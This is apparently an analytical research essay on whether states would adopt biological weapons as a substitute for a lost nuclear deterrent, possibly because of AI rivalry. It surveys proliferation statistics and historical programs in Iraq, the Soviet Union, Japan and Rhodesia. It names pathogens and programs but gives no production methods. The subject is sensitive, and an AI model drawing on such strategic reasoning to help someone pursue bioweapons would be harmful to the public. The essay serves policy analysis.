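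A government could try to avoid this problem by announcing that it had a terrible pathogen without saying which. Its rival might not believe it, because nuclear powers can prove their weapons work by testing them, but nobody can safely do that with a contagious disease. The announcement would also prompt the rival's intelligence services to start looking for the laboratory. Koblentz doubts that secrecy protects a program well anyway, because people defect. Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek revealed secrets of the Soviet program, and Hussein Kamal did the same for Iraq's.

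Koblentz concludes that biological weapons could do unacceptable damage but can't give a state an "assured" ability to do so. That is a serious defect in a replacement for second-strike capability, which deters because the enemy is nearly certain that retaliation will follow.

### Cheaper than what?

Pilch and Pomper say that biological weapons generally cost less than nuclear weapons and are technically easier to develop. Poor Toulabi accepts that many countries could make crude biological weapons on a small scale, but he thinks building one that could kill large numbers of people involves scientific, financial and organizational obstacles comparable to those of a nuclear program. He says only the American and Soviet programs set out to kill on a nuclear scale, and only they were large and sophisticated enough to do it.

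Even if Pilch and Pomper are right, the comparison applies to a country choosing its first weapon of mass destruction. A country that already has nuclear weapons has made most of the investment in reactors, designers, missile crews and doctrine. It would be choosing between a new biological program and a somewhat larger or better hidden nuclear force, and the nuclear option looks much better. More warheads, decoys or another means of delivery would add to a threat that the rival already believes. Building them is legal, or at least less scandalous than a secret biological program, and carries no risk of infecting the country's own people. Russia, for example, responded to its worries about American missile defenses by developing a nuclear torpedo.

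Speed matters as well as cost. Koblentz's doubts apply most strongly to a state that needs a dependable deterrent soon, since it would have to develop an unfamiliar weapon, build it in secret and then convince its rival that it worked. The state could deploy decoys for its missile trucks much sooner. A state that already has a biological program is an exception, because it could expand that program and its rival might already suspect what it had.

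Biological weapons have another weakness as a deterrent against a country with very advanced AI. In the discussion under *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a commenter suggests that such a country might fear retaliation less because it could scatter its AI systems and restore them from backups. The reply is that a government with automated industry might have less reason to protect its civilians. If so, a pathogen would deter it less than a nuclear bomb would, because a pathogen kills people but leaves factories and data centers standing. Most governments would presumably still care a great deal about a pandemic, but the possibility that some would not is one more reason for a threatened state to keep its nuclear weapons.

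### What a desperate government might accept

Koblentz shows that a sensible government would prefer a nuclear deterrent to a biological one. But a government that thinks it is about to lose its nuclear deterrent might instead compare a poor biological deterrent with none, and accept a weapon that no stable state would want.

The reply is somewhat persuasive because deterrence doesn't always need certainty. Suppose a country considering an attack thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the defender will release a pathogen and kill five million of the attacker's people. The expected loss is 500,000 lives, which most of the things countries fight about wouldn't justify. The defender also doesn't need to control the disease. If it plans to use the weapon only after its own destruction, the danger to its own population may not seem like much of an objection.

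A fail-deadly biological deterrent would endanger the country's own people from the day the program starts. It has to stay ready for years without being released, and an accident during that time could infect them. Vaccinating them would reduce that danger, if a vaccine existed, but a mass vaccination campaign would be hard to hide or explain. Other states would also find the threat hard to believe in any dispute short of national survival, because a government that still had something to lose would be threatening to make its own people sick over something like a trade embargo.

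Timing is a bigger problem for the desperation argument. Desperation may come suddenly, during a crisis or after a rival's breakthrough, while a new weapons program takes years. A state would need to start work on a biological deterrent before it was desperate, when it still had time to build decoys and warheads instead. AI tools might shorten the work, but that would involve the direct route. Otherwise, the states that could act on desperation are mainly those that already have programs.

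Desperate governments sometimes make bad decisions, and a leader may want revenge as much as deterrence. Revenge doesn't require the enemy to know about the weapon. This makes it harder to rule out a secret biological arsenal on strategic grounds, because Koblentz's argument is about deterrence and the people who order an arsenal may have a different goal.

### What the statistics show

If biological weapons were a substitute for nuclear ones, countries that wanted nuclear weapons but didn't have them yet should historically have been more likely to start biological programs, and countries that had them should have been less likely to. If the weapons were complements, countries should have tended to seek them together.

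In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, Horowitz and Narang (2014) tested this with data on nearly every country from 1945 to 2000. They recorded whether each country was pursuing or possessed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in each year, and counted 16 countries that pursued biological weapons and 11 that possessed them. They used hazard models, which estimate how likely a country is to start a program in a given year if it hasn't already started one. Some of the models also accounted for factors such as wealth, nuclear-armed allies, treaty membership and domestic unrest.

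Horowitz and Narang found that countries pursuing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were generally more likely to pursue the other two kinds as well. In their simplest model, a country pursuing nuclear weapons was about 2.3 times as likely as others to start pursuing biological weapons in a given year. With additional factors included, the estimate fell to about 2 and was no longer statistically significant. For countries that already had nuclear weapons, the estimated chance of starting a biological program was practically zero. They concluded that countries with nuclear weapons lose interest in the other kinds and sometimes give them up. If nuclear weapons meet a demand that biological weapons would otherwise meet, losing nuclear weapons might revive interest in biological ones.

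Poor Toulabi reran the analysis in his 2021 thesis and found that the data file behind the published results did not match the published lists of programs. Seven countries had different dates, and the programs of another seven were missing. When he used the published lists instead, the link between pursuing nuclear weapons and starting a biological program shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

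By Horowitz and Narang's own count, most nuclear powers had biological weapons before they got the bomb. A country that already has biological weapons can't start a program, so a hazard model drops it from the group at risk. This explains the near-zero figure for nuclear powers more simply than the idea that the bomb satisfied their demand for biological weapons. Many of them also kept their chemical and biological arsenals for years after getting the bomb, which would be surprising if it had made those arsenals unnecessary.

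Poor Toulabi also built a new dataset, using case studies, government archives and other sources to check accusations that earlier researchers had often taken from US officials. He found that only six countries possessed biological weapons between 1945 and 2000, compared with 11 in the earlier count. In *The myth of the "poor man's atomic bomb"* (2023), he develops his criticism of the older data and argues that the metaphor leads analysts to expect these weapons to spread, especially in poorer countries.

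With the new data, possessing nuclear weapons no longer had a significant effect on whether a country started a biological program. Depending on the model, countries with nuclear weapons were anywhere from slightly less likely to about twice as likely to start one. Poor Toulabi says that pursuing nuclear weapons had no significant effect either, but this is too strong. In his simplest model, pursuing them made a biological program about 2.6 times as likely, which was statistically significant. When he included the other factors, the estimate fell to 1.6 and was no longer significant. Chemical and biological programs clearly went together, and poorer countries were not noticeably more likely to start a biological program.

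He found that countries with a nuclear-armed ally were about 60 percent less likely to start a biological program in a given year, which fits the substitution argument better than he suggests. This may be because they felt safe, or because the ally would have objected. If they felt safe, AI could make even countries without nuclear weapons more likely to start a program by making their ally's protection look unreliable.

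These estimates rest on very few cases. In Horowitz and Narang's data, only five countries pursued nuclear and biological weapons at the same time, for a total of 60 of more than 7,000 country-years. Changing the dates of one or two programs could change the result. Partly for this reason, Poor Toulabi also compared the cases directly, looking for combinations of conditions that went with the start or end of a program.

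He could date the start of seven biological weapons programs since 1946. Egypt, France, North Korea and Iraq (twice) started five of them, each when the country had little unrest at home and a rival with biological weapons. The white-minority governments of Rhodesia and South Africa started the other two, wanting weapons to use against domestic opponents. Neither pattern included a nuclear-armed rival. He also found that Britain and France dropped offensive biological research as their priorities shifted to nuclear weapons, which is some of the best evidence that nuclear weapons can reduce the demand for biological ones.

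This doesn't imply that a nuclear state would go back to biological weapons if its nuclear deterrent failed. Poor Toulabi found no case in which the opposite of the conditions that led to one outcome was enough to produce the opposite outcome. More importantly, no country in either dataset lost a nuclear deterrent to a rival's technology. The statistics can be evidence against the general idea that biological weapons are a poor man's atomic bomb, but we can't use them to predict what Russia would do if it thought rivals could now detect its submarines.

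### Iraq in 1990 and 1991

Iraq comes closest to fitting the substitution argument. It tried to develop biological weapons in the 1970s, gave up in 1978 after poor management and little progress, and started again in 1985. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that the new program was "a stopgap measure" because nuclear weapons would take long to develop. Poor Toulabi knows of only one other case in which officials described a program this way. Israel started a crash chemical program in the 1950s to have a cheap unconventional weapon while it waited for nuclear ones.

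After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq hurried to turn its biological research into weapons. By the time the US-led coalition attacked in January 1991, it had deployed 200 bombs and 25 ballistic missiles carrying biological agents, according to *Iraq's biological weapons. The past as future?* (1997). The agents were anthrax, botulinum toxin and aflatoxin, none of which could have caused a pandemic. The weapons would probably have had little military effect, because the arsenal was small, the munitions spread their contents badly, and the coalition controlled the air and had crippled Iraq's command system. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for Saddam Hussein's weapons after the 2003 invasion, agreed that the munitions were inefficient.

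The survey group's final report, in a passage reprinted by Daily Alert, describes a meeting in early January 1991 at which Saddam chose targets for the biological weapons. Israel came first, and he wanted the strikes to concentrate on Tel Aviv. The Saudi cities of Riyadh and Jeddah were also on the list, as were US forces if they attacked with unconventional weapons. He asked for agents that would last, "the many years kind," which presumably meant anthrax.

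Iraq later described what sounds more like a last-resort deterrent. According to the Washington Institute, a think tank, Iraq admitted that it had sent missiles with chemical and biological warheads to the south and west of the country. Saddam intended to launch them at Israel or Saudi Arabia if a weapon of mass destruction hit Baghdad. Some officials claimed that he had authorized his commanders in advance to launch. Under such an order, destroying the leadership would not have prevented retaliation. A fail-deadly deterrent works the same way, though in this case people, not a machine, would have decided whether to launch.

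Iraqi officials had an obvious reason to describe their weapons as purely defensive after losing the war, and the claim about launch authority is also unproven. But the records made at the time partly support them, since Saddam did make an attack on US forces conditional. Captured Iraqi records that Trench Art describes in *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War* show that he was similarly cautious about chemical warheads, which he would allow only if there was "a great necessity." He probably saw his unconventional missiles mainly as a last resort, though the target list is also consistent with a less restrained plan against Israel.

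Whether Iraq's biological weapons deterred anyone is a separate question. The United States knew something about the arsenal, though not the details. The Washington Institute's *The Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (1991) reported that Saddam had said Iraq had missiles able to carry biological weapons, and that American officials had already said Iraq could wage biological warfare.

The US Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons* cites one estimate that put the chance of an Iraqi chemical or biological attack at 50 percent. The CIA thought Iraq was "virtually certain" to use chemical weapons if an offensive pushed its forces back. The coalition attacked anyway, and Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons.

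Iraq's arsenal did not prevent the air war or the ground war. It might have helped to prevent a nuclear attack or a march on Baghdad, but there are simpler explanations for why neither happened. The coalition's stated aim was to liberate Kuwait, and it was winning easily without nuclear weapons. Iraq also doesn't seem to have announced in advance that it would respond with biological weapons if Baghdad were struck with a weapon of mass destruction, and the coalition couldn't have been deterred by a condition it didn't know about.

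American threats may have worked better. Before the Gulf War, Secretary of State James Baker warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, that the United States could avenge a chemical or biological attack and eliminate the regime. Saddam took the possibility of a nuclear strike seriously. This fits Koblentz's view of the two kinds of weapons, although nobody can be sure why Saddam held back. Egypt also did not use biological weapons in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, although Terrill's monograph on that war and the Gulf War notes that their possible use was a serious concern.

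The 2003 war is an even worse precedent for a biological deterrent. In an essay for Rorotoko about his book *Living Weapons*, Koblentz recalls that Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN there could be "no doubt" that Saddam had biological weapons. Every American allegation about them turned out to be wrong, and the Iraq Survey Group found no sign of biological weapons research after 1991. But deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, and the United States invaded partly because it believed Iraq had biological weapons. A weak state that lets its rival suspect it of having a biological weapons program may invite a preventive attack.

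### Which states might do it

A great power with its own advanced AI has the least reason to replace a lost deterrent with biological weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers China, which has about 600 nuclear warheads, and concludes that the United States probably could not disarm it even after winning the race to AGI. China could use its own AI to strengthen its industry and its second strike, and American doubts about a first strike would give it time to do more. The essay mentions that China could also invest in new weapons of mass destruction. China would be one of the countries best able to develop biological weapons, but it would have many better ways to protect itself.

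Nuclear powers with little AI are in a more difficult position. The essay predicts that Russia's economy and conventional forces will become obsolete, leaving nuclear weapons as its only real source of influence. Nuclear threats are too drastic for most disputes, and so would be a threat to start a pandemic. If Russia's problem is gradual decline, a biological deterrent would not fix it. Such a deterrent would become more tempting only if Russian leaders thought a disarming strike was close and did not trust their remaining options.

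Russia has relevant experience, because the Soviet Union ran an enormous biological program alongside an enormous nuclear arsenal. It evidently wanted biological weapons even while it had a nuclear deterrent. Pilch and Pomper also point to a 2012 essay in which Vladimir Putin predicted that future weapons, including some based on genetics, would be "comparable in effect to nuclear weapons" but more acceptable politically and militarily. They caution that his meaning is unclear, and predicting such weapons is different from developing them. Still, the leader of a nuclear power described them as having an advantage over nuclear weapons.

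North Korea fits the substitution argument better than Russia does. Its smaller nuclear arsenal is easier to destroy or intercept, and it has less money to build a larger one. The United States already accuses it of having an offensive biological program, so it might not have to start from nothing. But China, its main trading partner, could punish it for a program that threatened to spread disease across their border. Among states with a nuclear deterrent, North Korea is probably the most likely to expand biological work if it lost that deterrent, though the public evidence doesn't show that it sees its program as a backup for its nuclear weapons.

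A state with neither nuclear weapons nor advanced AI has no nuclear deterrent to lose, but AI could make its army look useless or its allies look unreliable. For such a state, biological weapons might really be cheaper than the alternative, and Koblentz thinks they may attract weaker countries facing overwhelming conventional forces. It would also be the least able to survive a preventive attack if a rival discovered the program. Iraq was in roughly this position in 1990, with five years of work on biological weapons behind it, a leader willing to order attacks on cities, and a war about to begin, but the weapons it loaded onto its missiles contained nothing that spreads from person to person.

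## Fear that a rival has a secret program

A government could want biological weapons simply because it thinks its enemy has them, even if its own nuclear forces are safe from attack. It might want to be able to retaliate in kind, or not want to be left behind. Its belief about the enemy can have this effect whether or not it is true. AI could therefore raise the risk by making governments more suspicious of each other, even if it doesn't improve anyone's ability to make the weapons.

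### Why biology breeds suspicion

Security dilemmas, like the one over protecting nuclear forces, are worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when the weapons favor the attacker. Nathan Paxton, in the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, cites Gregory Koblentz's view that biological weapons meet both conditions.

Defensive and offensive work are hard to tell apart. A country developing a vaccine against a dangerous disease has to grow the pathogen and test the vaccine on infected animals, and a weapons program may begin in much the same way. The Soviet Union did both kinds of work, often in the same institutes. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists seven goals of Soviet defensive research, one of which was to estimate how much damage an enemy's agents could do. A purely defensive program would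 need that estimate too, but a foreign spy who found it would have good reason to be alarmed.

Tristan Volpe, another contributor to the collection, adds that drug companies use equipment that could also make agents for weapons, so a state can hide weapons work inside a real medical institute. The state can also quickly redirect civilian research to military purposes, although turning a pathogen into a working weapon remains difficult.

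Experts disagree about whether biological weapons favor the attacker. Koblentz thinks they do, because the possible agents are numerous, potent, and hard to defend against. Paxton notes that other experts think the defender has the advantage, and that nobody has good data on the question.

Small programs also give intelligence agencies little to see. A large military program may have special munitions, dedicated units, training exercises and a written doctrine, as Cross and Carus explain, but a small one looks like any other laboratory. Even states with large programs rarely keep stockpiles, because they plan to produce and fill the weapons when they need them. Many reports mention that Taiwan had, or may have had, a biological program in the 1970s and 1980s, but none gives details. Much more is known about Taiwan's nuclear program, which was just as secret.

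Analysts who can see little of a rival's work have to rely on what they already believe. Paxton's example is botulinum toxin, a potential weapon that American companies make in large quantities for medical and cosmetic use. How an adversary interprets this production probably depends on what it already thinks of American intentions. American analysts probably have the same problem with Iran, which also makes the toxin and is a popular destination for cosmetic treatment.

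### The dead zone

Inspections could reduce this kind of suspicion, but they work much better for some technologies than for others. Volpe and Jane Vaynman compared the weapons technologies of the past 150 years and found that two features matter most. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, because inspectors have to look very closely when the two are hard to tell apart. The other is how far the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, because a close look at a highly integrated technology will reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

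| | Isolated technology | Widely integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: inspections are relatively easy to accept | Many conventional weapons: inspections could expose secrets, but less inspection is needed |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | Nuclear fuel production: inspections must be intrusive, but states can tolerate them | Biotechnology, cyber capabilities and AI: inspections must be intrusive, and states won't tolerate them |

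Volpe calls the last combination a "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector at a civilian nuclear plant learns very little about the country's army. But an inspector at a biotechnology company might see valuable trade secrets, and one at a biodefense laboratory might learn things that would help an attacker. Cross and Carus write that even a very intrusive and expensive verification system might miss violations. Volpe and Vaynman found almost no arms control agreements for technologies in the dead zone. The only exception is the BWC, which has no verification system.

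A state with no biological weapons program has no good way to prove it to its rivals. If it refuses to let inspectors into a laboratory, they can't tell whether it is hiding weapons work or protecting trade secrets.

AI is in the dead zone too, according to Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The same software can manage a company's supply chain or an army's, and an inspector would need access to algorithms and training data to tell which it was doing. Vaynman and Volpe expect other governments to notice major AI breakthroughs, because companies develop most of the technology and like to publicize it. But a state could hide military projects behind this visible commercial work, and they warn that this could cause suspicion.

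They also think AI will make biology harder to monitor, because a laboratory could switch a drug discovery model to designing pathogens with no outward sign. That concern depends on AI being useful for biology, but the indirect route depends only on their other point, that AI gives governments a reason to distrust each other and no easy way to check their suspicions.

### How AI rivalry could deepen the suspicion

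The claim that distrust over AI would spread to biology is an inference, but a fairly modest one, because analysts rely so much on what they already believe. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has a secret bioweapons program. It then discovers a new military laboratory that is twice as likely to exist if the rival has a program as if it doesn't. The government should now put the chance at about 10 percent. If an AI race had already convinced it that the rival was bent on domination, it might have started at 20 percent, and the same laboratory would raise its estimate to 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a military planner would find a one in three chance much harder to ignore than a one in ten chance.

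An AI race could also cut off information that would correct such an estimate. Governments afraid of losing AI secrets might turn away foreign researchers, end joint projects and classify more work. Those restrictions could easily reach biology, since many biologists now use AI. Scientists who visit each other's laboratories learn roughly who is working on what, and officials who talk regularly can ask about a strange new building before they assume it is for weapons. Without that contact, a government could mistake the secrecy around a rival's AI model for a sign of a weapons program.

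It's hard to say how much this would matter, because contact doesn't always reassure people. In August 1972, four Soviet officials led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American bioweapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories. Zilinskas writes that the conversion had hardly begun and that Petrovsky complained about how superficial the visit was. Around the same time, Soviet biologists were learning from contacts with Western scientists how far behind they were, which became an argument for a bigger weapons program.

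Rivalry can also increase fear through false accusations. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet program, testified in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the Soviet Union began accusing the United States in 1949 of using biological weapons all over the world, most famously in the Korean War. He said the campaign went on for decades and that all of the accusations were fabricated. A government makes such claims mainly to influence other countries, but its own officials and scientists hear them too, and most have no way of knowing that the claims are false.

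### The Allied programs of the Second World War

Britain started a bioweapons program in 1937. Canada began considering one in the late 1930s, and the United States set up its own in 1943. Cross and Carus say the Allies organized these programs so they could retaliate if Germany used biological weapons. But Zilinskas says Germany had no offensive program and, at most, a rudimentary defensive one. Unauthorized work by the SS was an exception.

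The Allies appear to have armed out of fear of a threat that barely existed. But Cross and Carus think that, at least in the United States, officials used poorly sourced reports about Germany to justify a program, and that the reports did not really drive the decision. Influential scientific advisers also wanted these programs, including Frederick Banting in Canada, Paul Fildes in Britain, and George Merck and Ira Baldwin in the United States. Such advocates knew that disease could in theory be a weapon but usually had only vague ideas about how an army would use it.

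The difference between a cause and a justification may matter less than Cross and Carus suggest. An adviser who wants a program has to persuade the people who control the money, and can use a frightening report to do so even if the report isn't why the adviser wants the program. If British and American leaders had been sure that Germany had no biological weapons, their advisers would have found it much harder to persuade them. Some research might have gone ahead anyway, because governments fund many speculative weapons during a world war, but the Allied programs probably wouldn't have been as large without the fear of Germany.

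Historians still disagree about which countries had programs at the time. Cross and Carus say that Poland set one up in the 1930s, either to counter a suspected Soviet program or to attack an occupying army covertly. Zilinskas says Poland had no offensive program at all. Intelligence officers in the 1930s had much less evidence and could hardly have been expected to get such questions right.

The Allied programs, a response to a mostly imaginary German one, seem to have encouraged the Soviet program. Soviet leaders learned of the Allied work soon after the war, and Zilinskas thinks they may have expanded their own program partly to match it. They were also influenced by Japan's program, which the Red Army found to be extensive when it captured the headquarters in Manchuria. The American scientist Theodor Rosebury had also published an article and a book that convinced Soviet leaders of the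 value of biological weapons, and some former Soviet weapons scientists called these publications the main reason for the buildup of the 1950s.

### Why the Soviet Union expanded its program

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive program. The Soviet Union chose to expand its own. Zilinskas dates that decision to some time between 1969 and 1971, before the country signed the BWC in April 1972, and most of the expansion followed the signing. The existing Soviet program was doing so badly that the military had considered closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who worked in its successor. Instead, the government built a far larger program around genetic engineering and hid much of it in an apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat. The agents it worked on included smallpox and pneumonic plague, so the new program was pandemic-capable.

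The official Soviet documents are still secret. Most of what is known comes from scientists who worked in Biopreparat, whose clearances were too low for them to know how the leadership made its decisions. Their accounts and Zilinskas's analysis offer three main explanations for the program: Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating, they feared falling behind in molecular biology, and ambitious scientists and officers pressed for it.

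**Belief in American cheating.** The Soviet Union correctly believed that the United States had a large biological weapons program in the 1960s. A top secret Soviet decree of August 1967 reviewed evidence of the American program and called for matching preparations. After Nixon announced the program's end in 1969, Soviet officials suspected that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. In 1970, a US Army journal published an article about "ethnic weapons," which would harm some populations more than others. The Soviet military would normally have published such an article only if it approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet readers probably assumed that the US Army worked the same way.

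The United States also deliberately encouraged the suspicion. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, describes how American intelligence used Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the United States, to pass on false information about a hidden American program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this deception "a horrendous mistake" in their history of the Soviet program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They say only that it may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held.

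Their most specific claim about the effect of this belief is that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same, as the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports. But anthrax isn't contagious, so even if the claim is right, this part of the expansion added almost nothing to the risk of a pandemic.

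It is also unclear how many top Soviet officials believed the American program existed. Soviet weapons scientists had to attend KGB briefings where officers told them that the United States was still doing offensive research, so the Soviet Union had to do it too. Some of the scientists found this argument crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the Americans had given up their weapons, but did not necessarily tell anyone else. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get money for new weapons. Some of the fear therefore probably came from people who knew the American program had ended.

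**Fear of lagging in molecular biology.** With the support of Stalin and then Khrushchev, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union from the 1930s until 1964. In the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with many contacts in the West, could see how fast the Americans were advancing. In 1970 or early 1971, he reportedly wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee, urging it to use the new biotechnology to develop weapons. He is said to have modeled his memorandum on one about nuclear weapons that a physicist had sent to Stalin in 1938. The armed forces were receptive because they were used to copying new American technology.

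The Soviet Union was behind in biology, and a bioweapons program was a way to get money for the field. A country falling behind in AI today is in a similar position, except that it can't catch up by working on pathogens and would presumably rather spend the money on chips. The parallel is closer if the country fears what AI will do for its rival's biology, but then the risk is no longer purely indirect.

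Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win political support for the program. Several said he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and money for the scientists he favored.

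His main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the Defense Ministry. Zilinskas suggests that Brezhnev may also have welcomed a big secret weapons program because it would show colleagues who opposed détente, his effort to improve relations with the United States, that he wasn't going soft. If so, the program grew partly because relations were getting better, the reverse of what the security dilemma predicts.

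More testimony supports lobbying than any other explanation, but the witnesses were scientists, who would know more about other scientists' lobbying than about generals' fears. Leitenberg and Zilinskas admit that they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons. A plausible reading is that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted the program for their own reasons, and that fear of the United States made it hard to refuse them. An official who doubted their claims would have had to show that there was no secret American program.

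### Is an arms race likely?

Cross and Carus think that a biological arms race is highly unlikely. Past arms races involved weapons that each side could see and count, such as battleships, bombers and missiles. A government can't measure a rival's biological weapons like this, so it would never know whether it had caught up. They also find little evidence that the security dilemma explains past programs. Even when a government seemed to be reacting to an enemy, it is not clear that matching the enemy was its main reason. In their account, scientific advisers and bureaucratic interests often mattered more than people realize. Only about two dozen countries have had organized programs since 1900. The number with programs at the same time peaked at ten in the late 1970s and is far lower today.

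Cross and Carus also point out that Russia has spent about a decade making accusations like the ones about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. If suspicion easily led to arms races, some country should have responded with a program of its own, but they know of no evidence that any has.

This is a weaker test than it seems, because hardly anyone outside Russia and its allies believed the accusations, so few other governments had reason to be frightened by them. The accusations are most likely to affect Russia's own government, if its officials have come to believe what their colleagues say in public. If they led Russia to expand the program it is suspected of having, the number of programs would stay the same.

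American accusations are a better test, because the US government does seem to believe that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs. Yet neither the United States nor any of its allies is known to have started one in response. This is good evidence for Cross and Carus, and it suggests that sincere fear of a rival's biological weapons is not enough to make a government want its own, at least if it has nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally.

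The historical record still has two weaknesses as evidence against the indirect route. First, a secret response would be hard to detect. Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence methods largely cannot find covert programs, especially small ones, so the lack of evidence for new programs is less reassuring than it would be for new missiles. Second, counting programs misses the growth of existing ones. The count would not have changed with the Soviet expansion after 1972, which was probably the most dangerous event in the history of biological weapons.

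Much of their article disputes a different claim, that advances in biology will lead states to want biological weapons. They call this technological determinism, and they are probably right that a new capability doesn't create a motive by itself. But this criticism doesn't apply to the indirect route, which requires a change in what governments want and no new biology. Cross and Carus describe intent as "highly contextual and liable to change," and they list new leaders, shifts in strategy and changes in perceived threats among the things that can change it. They also accept that fear of enemy programs motivated states to acquire biological weapons, especially before the BWC. An AI race that made governments feel threatened would therefore be the kind of event they consider important.

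Their doubts about military usefulness do apply, however. Learning that a rival has a weapon of little use gives a government little reason to build one too. A frightened government could instead buy vaccines, masks and detectors, or threaten to retaliate with the forces it already has. These responses are legal and don't require it to keep a dangerous secret for decades. Defensive research is not a weapons program, but it has risks because it puts pathogens in more laboratories and may alarm the rival in turn.

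A government might also train people and acquire equipment so that it could make weapons later. Analysts of nuclear proliferation call this hedging. Paxton says there is no evidence that any state has deliberately hedged with biological weapons, though hedging would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary biotechnology industry.

Fear of a rival's program is therefore more likely to enlarge an existing program than to start one in a country that has none. The Soviet Union already had weapons scientists, a general whose career depended on them, and leaders who could not easily check what he told them. If the United States is right that Russia and North Korea have biological weapons programs, they may be in a similar position today. Officials in either country who wanted a larger program would only have to persuade a few leaders that the United States might have biological weapons, and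 an AI race would make those leaders easier to persuade.

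## War and military defeat as triggers

Governments react to events as well as to forecasts. A military shock is a war, defeat or display of new weapons that convinces a state its existing forces no longer protect it. AI would cause such a shock if, for example, autonomous drones destroyed a respected army in a week. Governments outside the war might then decide that their own armies were obsolete.

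A shock could lead a state to start a bioweapons program, enlarge an existing one, or use a weapon it already has. Starting or enlarging a program takes years, so a state is more likely to do either during a long war, or in the years after a short one, than in the middle of a crisis. A state could use an existing weapon within days, but very few states have one. A shock can also have one of these effects without the others. After invading Kuwait, for example, Iraq rushed to put biological agents into bombs and missiles but didn't use them.

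### Programs and wars since 1900

The number of biological weapons programs has not risen and fallen with great power war. Cross and Carus count seven states with programs between the world wars, as tension rose in Europe, but the number peaked at ten in the late 1970s, when the great powers were not fighting each other. The date of the peak depends on which accusations a historian believes, and it may have been as late as 1990, with about eight programs. The number is historically low today, even counting Iran and China, and as far as anyone knows, the war in Ukraine has not raised it.

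The dates when programs started fit the shock argument better. A list from A.T. Still University dates Japan's program to 1932, the year after its army occupied Manchuria, and Italy's to 1934, the year before it invaded Ethiopia. *The Germy Paradox* (2019), from Eukaryote Writes Blog, dates Israel's program to 1948, during its war of independence, and Rhodesia's to 1975, during a guerrilla war. France's first program, in 1922, and North Korea's, in the 1960s, fit less well. The dates are also rough, as the blog puts Japan's program in the 1940s, about a decade later than the university does.

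Even exact dates couldn't show how much war matters, because programs are much rarer than wars. Poor Toulabi could date the start of only seven programs since 1946, and the data for 1945 to 2000 cover more than 7,000 country-years, so the average country had roughly a one in 1,000 chance of starting a program in a given year. If being at war made a start five times as likely, a country that fought for four years would still have only about a 2 percent chance of starting a program in that time. War could therefore greatly raise the chance of a bioweapons program even though very few wars lead to one, and seven cases are too few to distinguish a fivefold effect from a coincidence.

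Secrecy probably also distorts the sample of known programs. Historians know most about programs whose governments later fell, because occupiers or successors opened the files and questioned the scientists. Governments that fall have often been fighting wars. A small program that a stable country secretly ran and closed in peacetime might never be counted, which would make war look like a more important trigger than it is.

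Defeat has ended programs as well as encouraged them. The German occupation ended France's program in 1940, and the Allied victory ended those of Germany and Japan in 1945. A defeat can trigger a program only if the defeated government survives or another government sees it happen. The scientist Paul Fildes thought the fall of France in June 1940 persuaded Lord Hankey, the minister in charge of the British work, to accept offensive biological weapons.

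### Japan in China

Japan was expanding when it ran its biological weapons program, so it doesn't fit the idea of a desperate state turning to such weapons. It had a powerful potential enemy in the Soviet Union, but it mostly used biological weapons against China, which was weaker. The program's main advocate was Ishii Shiro, an army doctor whom Cross and Carus list alongside the scientific advisers who pushed for the Allied programs.

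Japan's biological weapons program became one of the largest of its time and was responsible for the only large-scale use of biological weapons on record. According to a history from NDU Press, almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese people, mostly civilians, killed in Japanese attacks. The occupation gave Ishii's organization prisoners to experiment on and a population that could not retaliate in kind. Opportunity explains the attacks better than fear does, since Japan is not known to have used biological weapons on American cities, even in 1945, when it was losing badly to an enemy that could retaliate.

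Japan's defeat ended its biological weapons program but spread the program's knowledge to other countries. The United States and several other countries protected Ishii's scientists from prosecution and recruited them for their own young programs, according to A.T. Still University. The end of a war can therefore reduce the number of programs while making the remaining ones more capable.

### Rhodesia

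Rhodesia is the clearest case of a government turning to biological weapons because its army was failing. Its white-minority government was fighting African nationalist guerrillas when a new government sympathetic to them took power in Mozambique. Small Wars Journal (2025) reports that this opened a second front 1,200 kilometers long, and Rhodesia did not have the soldiers or money to hold it. Robert Symington, a professor at the country's medical school, proposed a chemical and biological program, and the intelligence service took it over.

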